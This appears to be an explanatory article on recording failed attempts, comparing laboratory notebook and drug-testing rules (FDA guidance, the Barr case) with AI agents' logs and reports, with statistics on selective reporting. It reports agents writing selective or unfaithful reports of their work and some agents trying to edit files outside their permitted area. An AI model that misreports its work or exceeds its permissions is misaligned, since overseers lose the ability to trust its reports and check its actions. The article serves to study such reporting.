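# Recording failed and abandoned attempts in laboratory notebooks and in AI agent work logs

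## What counts as a failed or abandoned attempt, and where it can be recorded

A laboratory notebook is the primary, dated record of a piece of research. Researchers write down as they work what they set out to test, how they did it, what happened and how they interpreted it. *Keeping Lab Notebooks in the NIH IRP* (NIH, 2024), a set of slides from the US government's medical research agency for its own laboratories, describes a record that covers the whole process, from the first hypothesis to the analysis, in enough detail for a scientifically literate outsider to repeat the work. The slides call for including outlying data points, experiments that failed or contradicted others, and experiments that somebody performed incorrectly, with a note saying so. The notebook is not a diary, and it need not include every message exchanged within the group.

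AI systems now do the kind of work that laboratory notebooks document. They run experiments, analyse data and write software for hours or days at a time, and the person who set the task often comes back to a short summary of the work. The system has usually also tried things that did not work. The software normally records these attempts because it stores each step, but the log is long and few people read it.

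### Agents, trajectories and reports

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An *agent* is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a file editor. The *harness* is the software that runs the model, passes its actions to the tools and stores what happened. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many things a harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how it recovers from failures and when it must stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

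The harness matters to whether failed attempts are recorded because it keeps the log, which the agent does not write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses this separation to study real programming sessions. The agent writes a plan before it acts and a report afterwards, and a researcher can check both against the harness's log of its actions.

The stored step-by-step record of a run is its *trajectory* (other common names are transcript and trace). Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it as a sequence:

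τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

Here u₀ is the user's request. Each of the k rounds that follow has a message m from the agent, a tool call c (such as opening a file or running a test) and an observation o, which is what the tool returned. The sequence ends with the agent's closing message, m_final. That message is one form of the *report*, the account of the work that the agent hands over at the end. A report can also be a research paper, or the description attached to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a shared codebase.

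Programmers who review a change usually start from the *diff*, the list of lines added and removed between the old and new versions of the code. The diff depends only on these two versions, so it is the same whatever steps led from one to the other.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow search function. It adds a cache (a store of earlier answers), but a test fails because the cache returns out-of-date results. The agent removes the cache, rewrites a loop instead, and the test passes. The diff contains only the rewritten loop, so it looks the same as if the agent had never tried the cache. The trajectory also includes the cache, the failing test and the removal. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's pull request mostly consists of the diff and the agent's own description, so a reviewer cannot readily see which alternatives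 failed.

### Four kinds of attempt

An *attempt* is one try at all or part of the task, with an outcome that the agent could keep or drop. (Anthropic's guide uses "trial" for one complete try at a task, so a trial can contain dozens of attempts.) People use "failed" to describe at least four different events.

A run can fail for technical reasons, such as a program crash, a lack of memory or an invalid setting, and produce no usable measurement. The reader then learns something about the set-up but almost nothing about the idea under test. NIH's *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2025) make the same distinction for laboratory records. Laboratories must retain all usable microscope images, including those that never lead to a publication, but not technically problematic images that the researcher discarded at once.

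A run can also work and still give an unwelcome result. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had an agent search for better ways to combine forecasts of euro-area growth. Over three searches and 661 experiments, every candidate method was labelled keep, discard or crash. A discarded candidate worked but did not beat the best score so far. Such results are evidence on the question itself, and readers also need them to judge how hard the winning method was to find.

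*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026), which covers 1,445 machine-learning trials on six tasks, shows how much the distinction matters. Control software, not the agent, marked each trial as kept, discarded (valid but no better) or invalid. On a task of classifying detector signals, 51% of the trials were discarded and 5% were invalid. On a task of training a small language model, 24% were discarded and 70% were invalid. More than half of the attempts failed on both tasks, but the signal task had a working set-up and many ideas that did not help, while most of the ideas on the language-model task never got a valid test. Half of the language-model task's 240 trials came from a single configuration in which every trial failed.

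An agent may also drop an approach before testing it. The agent writes that it will try one method and then another, but the first is good enough or the budget runs out, and it never tries the second. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents left on average 27.7% of their planned steps undone, though the figure is rough because they matched plans to actions by six broad types, such as reading and writing. Whether the untested method works is still unknown, but a successor who reads that it "did not work out" will probably skip it.

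The last event is a *reverted edit*, an edit made and then undone, like the cache in the example. The final files contain no trace of it. Agents undo edits for many reasons, such as a failed test, a lower score, a tidier solution, or an objection from the user. Estes and colleagues count reverted edits, together with the checks that followed them, as evidence on whether a different solution would have been better, which is one of the things reviewers most want to know.

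These events overlap because "reverted" describes what happened to a file, while the other labels describe what happened to an idea. In Shin's loop, the agent goes back to the best script whenever a candidate fails to improve the score, so each unwelcome result is also a reverted edit. In other setups, an agent may undo an edit without ever running it. Two broader terms are also useful. A *failed run* is any attempt that the agent ran and that produced an error, an invalid result or an unwelcome result. An *abandoned approach* is a line of work that the agent gave up, whether or not there was evidence that it failed.

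Who applies the label also matters. Wong gave the agent no part in choosing it. The research agent in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) also logged every attempt as accepted, discarded or aborted by an error, but it chose the labels itself. An agent that mistakes a bug in its script for a bad result will record a sound idea as refuted, and that record can be corrected only from the tool output in the trajectory.

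### Three places of record

An attempt can survive in the full trajectory, in the agent's working notes, or in the report.

The trajectory is the most complete of these records but the hardest to use, because failed attempts are scattered among file listings, command output and code that the agent later replaced. They may not be marked as failures.

Working notes are files that the agent writes during the work, for itself or for whoever continues it, and they are the closest equivalent to a traditional notebook. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which an agent spent several days writing software to predict the properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent kept a progress file, which Mishra-Sharma compares to lab notes. He advises that such a file should list failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions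 will otherwise try the same approaches again. His sample entry names a numerical method that failed on the equations, briefly gives the reason, and names the replacement.

Notes of this kind can record attempts that have been removed from the code. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent saved a version of the code for each hypothesis it accepted and removed the rejected ones from the working files, so the version history contained only successes. The research log had an entry for each rejected hypothesis. The log eventually grew too long for the agent to take in at once, so the agent wrote a shorter digest to supplement it. Harnesses handle the same problem within a single run by *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary so that the agent can go on working.

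Notes range from loose remarks to a full *attempt record*, a list with one entry for every attempt, including those that failed or were dropped. Shin's results table is one. Each row gives the experiment's number, score and outcome, and the row stays in the table even when the agent reverts the edit.

The report is the shortest of the three and the one that people read. In the search function example, the trajectory includes the cache, the failing test and the removal in full. The notes might have a line about the cache returning out-of-date results. The report might be just two sentences: search is faster, and the tests pass. The failed attempt is still on record, but a colleague who reads only the report may well suggest adding a cache.

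### Material attempts and the disclosure rate

No one wants a report that lists every mistyped command. An attempt is *material* if its disclosure could change how a reader judges the result or what the reader checks next. The *disclosure rate* is the share of the material attempts in a trajectory that the report mentions:

disclosure rate = material attempts that the report mentions ÷ material attempts in the trajectory

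Suppose an agent makes 12 attempts in a run. Five are typing errors that it corrects at once. The other seven are material, and the report mentions two of them, so the disclosure rate is 2/7, or about 29%. Counting the typing errors would lower the rate to 2/12, or about 17%, and penalise the agent for leaving trivial errors out of its report.

Now suppose the agent ran one of the seven with three different settings. One person might count that approach as a single attempt and another might count it as three, even though the run and the report are the same.

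| How the approach with three settings counts | Material attempts | Mentioned | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one attempt | 7 | 2 | 2/7, about 29% |
| As three, none of which the report mentions | 9 | 2 | 2/9, about 22% |
| As three, all of which one sentence in the report covers | 9 | 4 | 4/9, about 44% |

A disclosure rate therefore means little without a rule for what counts as one attempt, when retries count as a single attempt, and whether one sentence can cover several attempts. Existing logs differ in what they count as one attempt. Wong has one record per trial, Shin has one row per script that the evaluator scored, and *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* has one entry per hypothesis.

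Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use a much finer unit, the single tool call, and find that reports refer to about one action in eleven. The choice of unit keeps this share low. Their typical session had 59 actions, their typical report had four claims, and they match each claim to at most one action. Even if every claim in such a report pointed to a different action, the report would cover only 4 of 59, or 7%. The actions counted also include every file the agent merely opened, so the share cannot be used as a disclosure rate.

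What counts as one attempt depends on the reader's question. If an agent tries three settings of one method, a reader who wants to know which options it has ruled out can treat them as one attempt. A reader who suspects that the agent picked its best score out of many should count three, since each setting was another chance to get a lucky result.

Deciding whether an attempt is material also takes judgement, and the kind of attempt does not settle it. Most crashes don't matter to a reader. But in some of the trials that Wong's software marked as invalid, the agent had tried to change files outside its permitted area, and a reviewer would surely want to know about those. A valid run with a poor score, on the other hand, may only repeat an earlier one. Whoever judges materiality should do so before reading the report, because afterwards the attempts that the agent chose to mention will start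 to look like the ones that mattered.

### Omission and false statement

Leaving an attempt out is a different fault from misdescribing it. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight, when the airline's database may or may not contain a reservation. If there is no reservation, the agent's statement is false. Suppose instead that the agent did get the reservation, but only after three payments failed. If it reports only the booking, its report is true, but the customer might still want to know about the failed payments in case one of them left a charge on the card.

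Research on agents' reports has mostly focused on false statements. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, define unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. Their annotators marked a report as unfaithful only when a claim in it conflicted with the records or went beyond them. Under that definition, a report that omits six failed approaches is faithful if the records support every claim it makes.

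The two faults also require opposite checking procedures. To find a false statement, a checker starts from a sentence in the report and looks for support in the trajectory. To find an omission, the checker starts from the trajectory, lists the attempts, decides which are material, and looks for each of those in the report. This takes more work and requires the counting rule, which a check for false statements doesn't need. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated separate rates for omissions and unsupported claims. They drew no conclusions from the rate of unsupported claims because the language model that judged the claims agreed poorly with their own hand coding.

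Some statements about failed attempts are false. An agent that writes "I tried a cache and it was slower" without having run the cache reports an untested approach as a failed one. An agent that writes "the first approach worked" when the third did denies that the first two failed. *Selective reporting* means reporting only the attempts that came out well. Every line of a selective report can be true, so a checker that compares each line with the log can miss the omissions.

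## What notebook rules require, and how far people keep to them

People report selectively too, and laboratories had rules for recording failed attempts long before AI agents had logs. Universities and research agencies tell scientists to record failed experiments, but their notebook rules mostly don't cover what the scientists publish. Drug regulators go further and require a company to keep a failed test result and show it to whoever decides whether to release the batch, because a company that repeats a test until it passes and reports only the pass can sell a bad batch.

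### Academic notebooks

In the slides where NIH tells its scientists to enter outliers, failed experiments and mistakes, it also tells them to include everything that happens in the experiment, planned or unplanned. They can add the troubleshooting they did. They correct errors but do not remove them, and the electronic notebook automatically keeps a history of the changes, called an audit trail. Researchers elsewhere who still use paper cross out the error, then sign and date the correction. They never skip or remove a page. An NIH notebook is a federal record, so destroying one is a serious offence. The head of the laboratory is expected to look through new entries from time to time.

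Other research rules are similar but vary in how plainly they mention failure. The *Checklist of Scientific Record Keeping Best Practices* (2014) from NHGRI, the genome research institute within NIH, lists "expected and unexpected" results among the things to discuss but has no separate item for failed experiments. The Powers Wiki's *Lab Notebook Guidelines*, from a laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, tells members to include both successful and unsuccessful experiments and data analyses, even if the work seems trivial. To keep this manageable, members write out a method in full once. When they repeat the experiment, they refer back to that page and note only what they changed.

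The Nebraska laboratory also forbids entries made weeks or months after the work. The rule probably matters more for failed experiments than successful ones. Someone who writes up a month of work in one sitting already knows which experiment worked, and the others will seem less worth describing than they did at the time.

Notebook rules require these records partly so that others can repeat the work. According to NIH, a notebook is also legal evidence that can support a patent application, help settle a patent dispute, or defend a researcher against an accusation of misconduct. The Nebraska laboratory adds that dated entries help students establish that their thesis work is their own. Recording failed experiments makes a notebook a stronger defence, because an investigator who finds only clean results can't tell whether the researcher left out other experiments or never ran them. Records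 of failures also help with troubleshooting and may save a later worker from repeating a failed approach.

Patent law affects how scientists describe failure. The National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* tells them to record even wild speculations, and not to erase mistakes or tear out pages. But it also tells them to avoid the word "abandoned", which has "tremendous legal significance". Under the older US system, which gave a patent to the first person to invent something, an inventor who had abandoned an invention could lose priority to a later inventor. A scientist who follows the guide will record each experiment but may be less clear about the decision to stop, which a successor needs to understand to know whether an approach is closed or merely paused.

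None of these rules defines what counts as one attempt, so two careful scientists could keep very different notebooks for the same week's work. The rules also apply only to the notebook, so a scientist who runs seven experiments, records all seven and publishes only the one that worked has followed them all.

### What "complete" means in a drug laboratory

Drug regulators sum up what they want from a record as ALCOA: attributable (to a person or a computer system), legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

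*Complete* is the criterion that covers failed attempts. In 2021 the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose guidance is used by inspectors of drug companies, defined a complete record as one that has all the information somebody would need to recreate an event, with none of it lost or deleted. The detail required depends on how critical the information is. Electronic records must also include the relevant metadata, such as who ran the test, when, and on which instrument. *ALCOA and Data Integrity*, a summary of the scheme's definitions in the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology, states that a complete record includes any repeat or reanalysis of a sample.

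The definition leaves some room for judgement, much as materiality does for an agent's report, but US law leaves less. Section 211.194 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires laboratory records to include "complete data derived from all tests necessary to assure compliance" with specifications. Those tests include any that the batch failed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this requirement in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). CGMP, or current good manufacturing practice, is the legal minimum for making drugs. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on binding regulations. According to the FDA, the records a company keeps and reviews must contain all data, including obvious errors and failing or suspect results.

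Most of the guidance deals with points at which a result could disappear. Much drug testing uses chromatography, in which an instrument separates the ingredients of an injected sample and draws a peak for each. An analyst could stop an injection that was going badly, so FDA expects the system to save data after each injection rather than at the end of the set. The audit trail should record aborted injections, and the company should investigate and justify them. An analyst could also reprocess the data afterwards, moving the baseline to make a peak look smaller or larger, so the company has to keep every reprocessed result, not only the final one.

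For paper records, FDA does not accept analysts writing results on loose sheets and throwing the sheets away after copying the results into a notebook, because a number can be lost in the copying. It recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, which make a missing page easy to notice. A company that issues numbered blank forms should account for all of them at the end, keep the spoiled ones, and write down why each was replaced.

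FDA also wants the people who can alter a computer system's files and settings to be independent of the people whose results it stores. There is a similar separation when an AI agent's harness keeps the log and the agent can't edit it, but the separation is lost if the agent can write to the folder that holds the log.

These requirements are still changing. European Union regulators published a draft of new documentation rules in July 2025, and the consultancy Pharma IT lists "traceable" as a tenth attribute in the draft. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that the regulators had finished reviewing comments on the draft by April 2026 but had not yet published a final text.

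### Testing into compliance

Regulators most want to prevent *testing into compliance*, which means repeating a test until the product passes and ignoring the failures. Suppose a tablet must contain between 90 and 110 percent of the labelled amount of its active ingredient. The first test gives 89, so the laboratory tests again, gets 91, and reports only the 91. Measurements vary a little between tests, so a batch that is slightly too weak will usually pass eventually if the laboratory keeps testing it (the arithmetic is in the next section). The 91 on the certificate is a real measurement, but the certificate leaves out the failed test.

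A laboratory can also hide the extra tests by calling them instrument checks, which analysts normally run with a standard solution before the real test. FDA has cited companies in warning letters for using actual samples in these checks, because a company can then see how the batch will do before any result officially counts. If a laboratory needs a real sample for the check, FDA says the sample should come from a different batch.

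The case FDA still cites on failed results is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey decided in February 1993. Barr was a drug manufacturer with sixty products on the market. After inspections in 1989, 1991 and 1992, the government asked the court for an injunction, partly because it believed Barr was releasing batches that had failed their tests.

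The government and Barr disagreed about what counted as a failure. The government argued that a batch fails whenever a single result falls outside the specification and the company can't show that the result is invalid. Barr argued that a first bad result is only a warning, and that a batch fails when further tests confirm it. Judge Alfred Wolin accepted neither position in full. He called the government's approach extreme, because under it one bad tablet in a million would be enough to fail a batch. He also accepted that laboratories make errors whose cause they never find. He used the neutral term "out-of-specification result" throughout the opinion to avoid assuming either side's definition of failure.

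But he rejected how Barr handled such results. When a chemical test failed and a laboratory investigation found no cause, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch as long as the average passed too. A batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 would go on sale, because the average is just above 90. The government's expert thought a two-in-three chance of being right was not good enough, and an FDA inspector called it a "real gamble" to assume that the true value was 91. Barr's own statistician also testified that two good retests did not justify throwing out a failed result.

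The court set no fixed number of retests to replace Barr's rule. It left the number to scientific judgement, which should take account of the product's history and the batch's other results. But it ruled that a company can't justify releasing a batch when only half or two-thirds of the tests pass, and that it must decide in advance at what point testing will stop. On the inspector's evidence, even five passes out of six would not outweigh an unexplained failure, though seven out of eight might. The court was more lenient about tests that use living microorganisms, which vary much more, and accepted retesting and averaging provided that Barr kept the first results in the calculation or used a proper statistical test to exclude them.

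The government also complained that Barr left bad results out of its reviews of past batches, which a company can use to show that its manufacturing process is reliable. The New Jersey court held that a company may exclude a result only if an investigation has traced it to an error by an analyst or operator. Good retests that merely cast doubt on a result are not enough. The review should cover every batch made by that process in the chosen period, and the company has to explain any gap in the series, so readers don't have to guess what is missing.

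Judge Wolin concluded that Barr had released batches "on the basis of selective data". He ordered the company to stop distributing 24 products until it had completed new studies of how it made them, and to carry out studies for another 15 while it continued to sell them under stricter testing. He also ordered Barr to recall batches that had failed their tests and retests but that it had released after a fresh sample passed. He did not shut the company down, partly because it had improved its records and procedures by the trial. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that a later consent order added a reporting requirement. For two years after FDA approved its new studies of a suspended product, Barr had to tell the agency about every out-of-specification result for that product, unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error.

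### How a laboratory sets a failed result aside

Some failed results are mistakes, and laboratories that could never discount them would reach wrong conclusions. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes how a company should decide whether to discount one.

The first stage takes place in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the solutions used in the test, if they are stable, and tells a supervisor. Without assuming a cause, the supervisor should go through the method with the analyst and check the raw data, calculations, instrument and reference standards. The laboratory can also test a particular explanation, for example by injecting the same solution again if it suspects that the instrument briefly malfunctioned. Such a repeat differs from testing into compliance because it is meant to find out what went wrong, and the first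 result stays on file whatever the repeat shows.

When an error is immediately obvious, such as a spilled sample, FDA wants the analyst to record what happened and stop the test rather than finish it to see the result. Otherwise the laboratory could mention the spill only when the result is bad.

If the laboratory finds no error of its own, the company begins a full investigation, which covers how it made and sampled the batch. The investigation may include more tests, preferably by a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. A written procedure must already state the maximum number of retests, and the company should not change that number after seeing the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the maximum number of retests, the company has to reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

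The investigation can end in three ways:

| What the investigation finds | What happens to the failed result | What happens to the batch |
|---|---|---|
| A documented laboratory error caused the failure | It stays on file with the explanation, but the retest results take its place in the decision | The company judges it on the retests |
| The failure reflects the quality of the batch | It counts | The company rejects it and investigates other batches that may have the same fault |
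| No cause, and no confirmation of the failure | It counts in full, alongside the retests | The company may release it, but only if a full investigation shows that the result does not reflect its quality |

A company has most to gain from being vague in the last row, where it could dismiss an unexplained result as a laboratory error. FDA lets a company invalidate a result only if somebody has observed and documented an event in the test that could reasonably have caused it. Good retests are not enough. FDA adds that laboratory errors should be fairly rare, so a company that keeps finding them has a problem with its training, its equipment or the care its staff take. Counting how often a laboratory attributes results to error is therefore one way to check its work.

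The procedure is a way to decide whether a failed run was invalid or merely unwelcome. FDA treats a failed result as real until someone shows that the run was invalid. An agent that dismisses a poor score as the product of a faulty run has often done much less to establish that the run was faulty. The agent may be right, but a reader would need the evidence and the original score to check.

FDA's numerical examples show why the company has to keep the separate results even when a summary of them is accurate. Each uses a specification of 90 to 110 percent. In the first, the original result is 89 and two retests give 90 and 91. The average of 90 passes, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. In the second, the results are 80, 85 and 105. The average is also 90, but the results are so scattered that they may be unreliable. Someone who saw only the average could not tell these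 two cases apart, or tell either from a batch that gave 90 every time.

In the third example, the original result is 89.5 and seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no error, nothing unusual happened during production, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. FDA accepts that the company might conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch's true quality, and release the batch. Seven of the eight results pass, the same proportion that the inspector in the Barr case had thought might be enough. The 89.5 still remains in the record as a valid result, and the people who decide on the release must consider it.

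A company also cannot drop a number simply because it looks out of place. Statistical tests can identify an outlier but not its cause. For chemical tests with little natural variation, FDA allows companies to use these statistical tests only as background information, never to invalidate a result.

The drug rules differ most from academic rules in that they cover the report as well as the notebook. The laboratory must give every individual result to the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches. If an outside laboratory did the testing and found no cause for the failure, FDA wants all the results to appear on the certificate that goes to the customer. In the terms used for agents, the rules require a disclosure rate of 100 percent for valid tests of a batch. They avoid most of the difficulty of counting results because the written test method defines what one result is.

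### How far people keep to the rules

Much of the evidence on drug companies comes from inspections. In its 2018 guidance, FDA wrote that it had increasingly found data integrity violations in recent years and that these had led to warning letters, import alerts and court-approved settlements. Its 2022 guidance on failed results still described firms that retest until they get a pass and then disregard the failure without a scientific reason. Neither document gives a rate. The number of violations found also depends on how many plants inspectors visit and how hard they look, so a rise could mean worse conduct or more or closer inspection.

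Some evidence on record keeping in academic laboratories comes from *Scientists Behaving Badly* (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 2005), which surveyed US scientists with NIH funding about their own conduct over the previous three years. Of the 3,247 who replied, 27.5 percent admitted to inadequate record keeping on their research projects. The true figure could well be higher, because scientists may have been reluctant to admit to poor records or may not have noticed them. The question covered illegible notes and lost files as well as missing experiments, so the result doesn't measure the share of scientists who leave out failures.

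Much more research concerns what scientists publish. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) sent an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States, asking whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. To encourage honesty, the researchers promised some respondents a donation to charity that would depend on how truthful their answers seemed. They estimated truthfulness with a scoring method that compared the answers with respondents' predictions about their colleagues.

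| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary survey | Admitted it, with the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything they had measured in a study | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how this would affect the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |

(A condition is one of the versions of an experiment that researchers compare, such as one in which participants get a treatment.) About half of the psychologists had thus reported some studies and left out others. The survey counted someone who had done this once in thirty years the same as someone who did it in every paper, so the figures do not give the share of studies that went unreported. Some omissions may also have been harmless, because researchers can leave a measure out of a paper for lack of space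 or because it had nothing to do with the question. Roughly a third of those invited took part, so the sample may differ from psychologists in general.

To work out what share of studies goes unpublished, a researcher needs a list of the studies that took place, from a source other than published papers. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used the records of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals it accepts. The paper traced what became of 221 of the survey experiments. All of the programme's experiments had passed the same kind of review before anyone knew the results, which makes it less likely that the unsuccessful ones were just bad ideas.

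Researchers published about 62 percent of the experiments with strong results and about 21 percent of those with null results, which gave no significant support to the hypothesis. Most of the gap arose before a journal was involved, because researchers never wrote up about 65 percent of the null results, compared with about 4 percent of the strong ones.

Franco and colleagues also asked researchers why they had not written up their null results. Of the 26 who gave detailed answers, 15 had abandoned the project because they thought a null result could not be published, even when they found it interesting themselves. Two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses with smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those two papers would not know that a better test had failed to support the hypothesis.

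The largest recent survey suggests that many scientists who value null results do not submit them to journals. *The State of Null Results* (2025), from the publisher Springer Nature, surveyed more than 11,000 researchers worldwide, and 98 percent saw value in null results. Of those who had obtained such results, 68 percent had shared them in some form, but only 30 percent had submitted them to a journal. Some may have shared them only in a conference talk, which leaves nothing for a later reader to find. People who care about null results were probably more likely to answer, so these figures may be too high.

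These three studies are about publication, and none of them examined notebooks. A psychologist who reported only the studies that worked may have kept complete notes on the rest. In the social science experiments, the programme had a record of every study, but most of the null results were never written up. Rules that improve notebooks will therefore do little to improve papers unless somebody compares the two, as a drug company's quality unit has to do. This seldom happens in academic research, because reviewers receive only the manuscript.

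## How hidden attempts change what a reported result means

A reviewer who has only the manuscript can't tell whether its main result was the researcher's first attempt or the best of fifty. This matters because most measurements involve some luck, and every extra attempt is another chance to get a good result by luck. A reader who knows the number of attempts can use school mathematics to estimate how much of the result could be due to luck.

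### False positives in repeated tests

A significance test assumes that there is no real effect, for example that a new method is no better than the old one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below a threshold, α, of 0.05. When there is no effect, a single test therefore gives a false positive 5% of the time.

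Suppose a researcher tests n methods, none of which works, and the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the others. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, and all n avoid one with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 0.05 and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 5% for one test, 23% for five independent tests and 64% for twenty. If a researcher runs twenty tests and publishes only a significant one, the published p-value is correct for that test. But a reader who assumes it was the only test will think the chance of getting a significant result by luck was 5%, when it was 64%.

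Similarly, a drug company can get a weak batch to pass by repeating the test until it does. Suppose a batch contains 89% of the labelled amount, the lower limit is 90%, and the measurements vary around the true value with a standard deviation (a typical error) of one percentage point. A single test has about a 16% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass is 50% after four tests and 82% after ten.

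Statisticians have two simple corrections for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

α′ = α / n

For twenty tests this gives 0.0025. It works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The Šidák correction finds the threshold at which the overall chance of a false positive is exactly α when the tests are independent:

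α′ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

For twenty tests this gives 0.00256, which is slightly more lenient.

Both corrections require the number of tests run. Under Bonferroni, a p-value of 0.01 is significant if the researcher ran five tests or fewer, but not if they ran six. Partial disclosure can also mislead. If an agent runs twenty tests and reports only two, a careful reader will correct for two and use a threshold of 0.025. The reader will then think the chance of at least one false positive is 5%, when it is actually 40%.

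### The best of many scores

Agents often report a score rather than a p-value. Suppose an agent tries 20 configurations of a question-answering program, scores each on 1,000 test questions, and reports the best score. Suppose also that all 20 have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would answer 70% of an unlimited supply of similar questions correctly. Assume for now that the errors in the scores are independent, as they would be if each configuration were tested on its own 1,000 questions.

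The typical error in one score, called its standard error, is

σ = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 points

A single score is about as likely to be too low as too high, but the best of 20 scores will almost always be too high. Any one configuration has about a 9% chance of scoring 72% or more, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 85%.

On average, the best of n scores is too high by κₙ × σ, where κₙ is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws, κₙ is about 1.87, so the best score is on average 1.87 × 1.45 = 2.7 points too high. The agent will typically report about 72.7% for a configuration that is no better than the 19 it dropped.

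| Configurations tried | κₙ | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The excess grows with the number of attempts, quickly at first and then slowly. An agent that tries two configurations but reports trying only one hides an excess of 0.8 points, about as much as an agent that tries 100 and reports trying 20 (0.9 points).

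The last column of the table covers the more usual case, in which all the configurations answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score rises together. Each score is then the true accuracy plus a shared error plus an error of its own. The correlation, ρ, is the shared error's portion of the total variance (the square of the standard error). The shared error can't affect which configuration wins, because it moves them all equally, and it averages out to zero. That leaves only the separate errors, which have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), so

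average excess = κₙ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.75 the square root is 0.5, and the excess in the example falls from 2.7 points to about 1.4.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models how picking the best of several noisy scores overstates improvement in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instruction. The software scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Errors shared across the versions made up about 40 to 56% of the noise in the measured gains, which would reduce the overstatement by roughly a quarter to a third.

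The model also covers configurations that differ in true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies in the example vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the standard error, and the errors are independent. The best of 20 scores will then be about 3.8 points above the average. Half of that lead comes from a better configuration and half from measurement error, so the reported score overstates the configuration's accuracy by about 1.9 points.

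With small test sets, the overstatement can be far larger. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final scores after 20 rounds with the same 16 questions were 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, a newer model started from an already good instruction. With 16 questions, it appeared to gain 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but its accuracy on the separate questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

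Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for better prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Some of that gap may be real, because the reference is an average over all the shortlisted prompts, weighted only mildly towards the better ones. When they chose the winner on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten such splits, the gap shrank by 0.7 to 0.9 points. That reduction is a better guide to how much the score had been inflated by using the same questions to choose the winner and to score it.

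### Expected performance for a given search budget

Researchers can make the number of attempts part of a result by reporting how the best score depends on it. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes this for machine learning, where researchers commonly try many settings and choose between them using validation data, which is separate from the final test data. The method uses the scores of all the runs to estimate the best validation score to expect from fewer runs.

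The best of n scores is at most v only if all n scores are at most v. If the runs are independent, that happens with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, where V is the score of one run. The probability that the best score is exactly v is therefore P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

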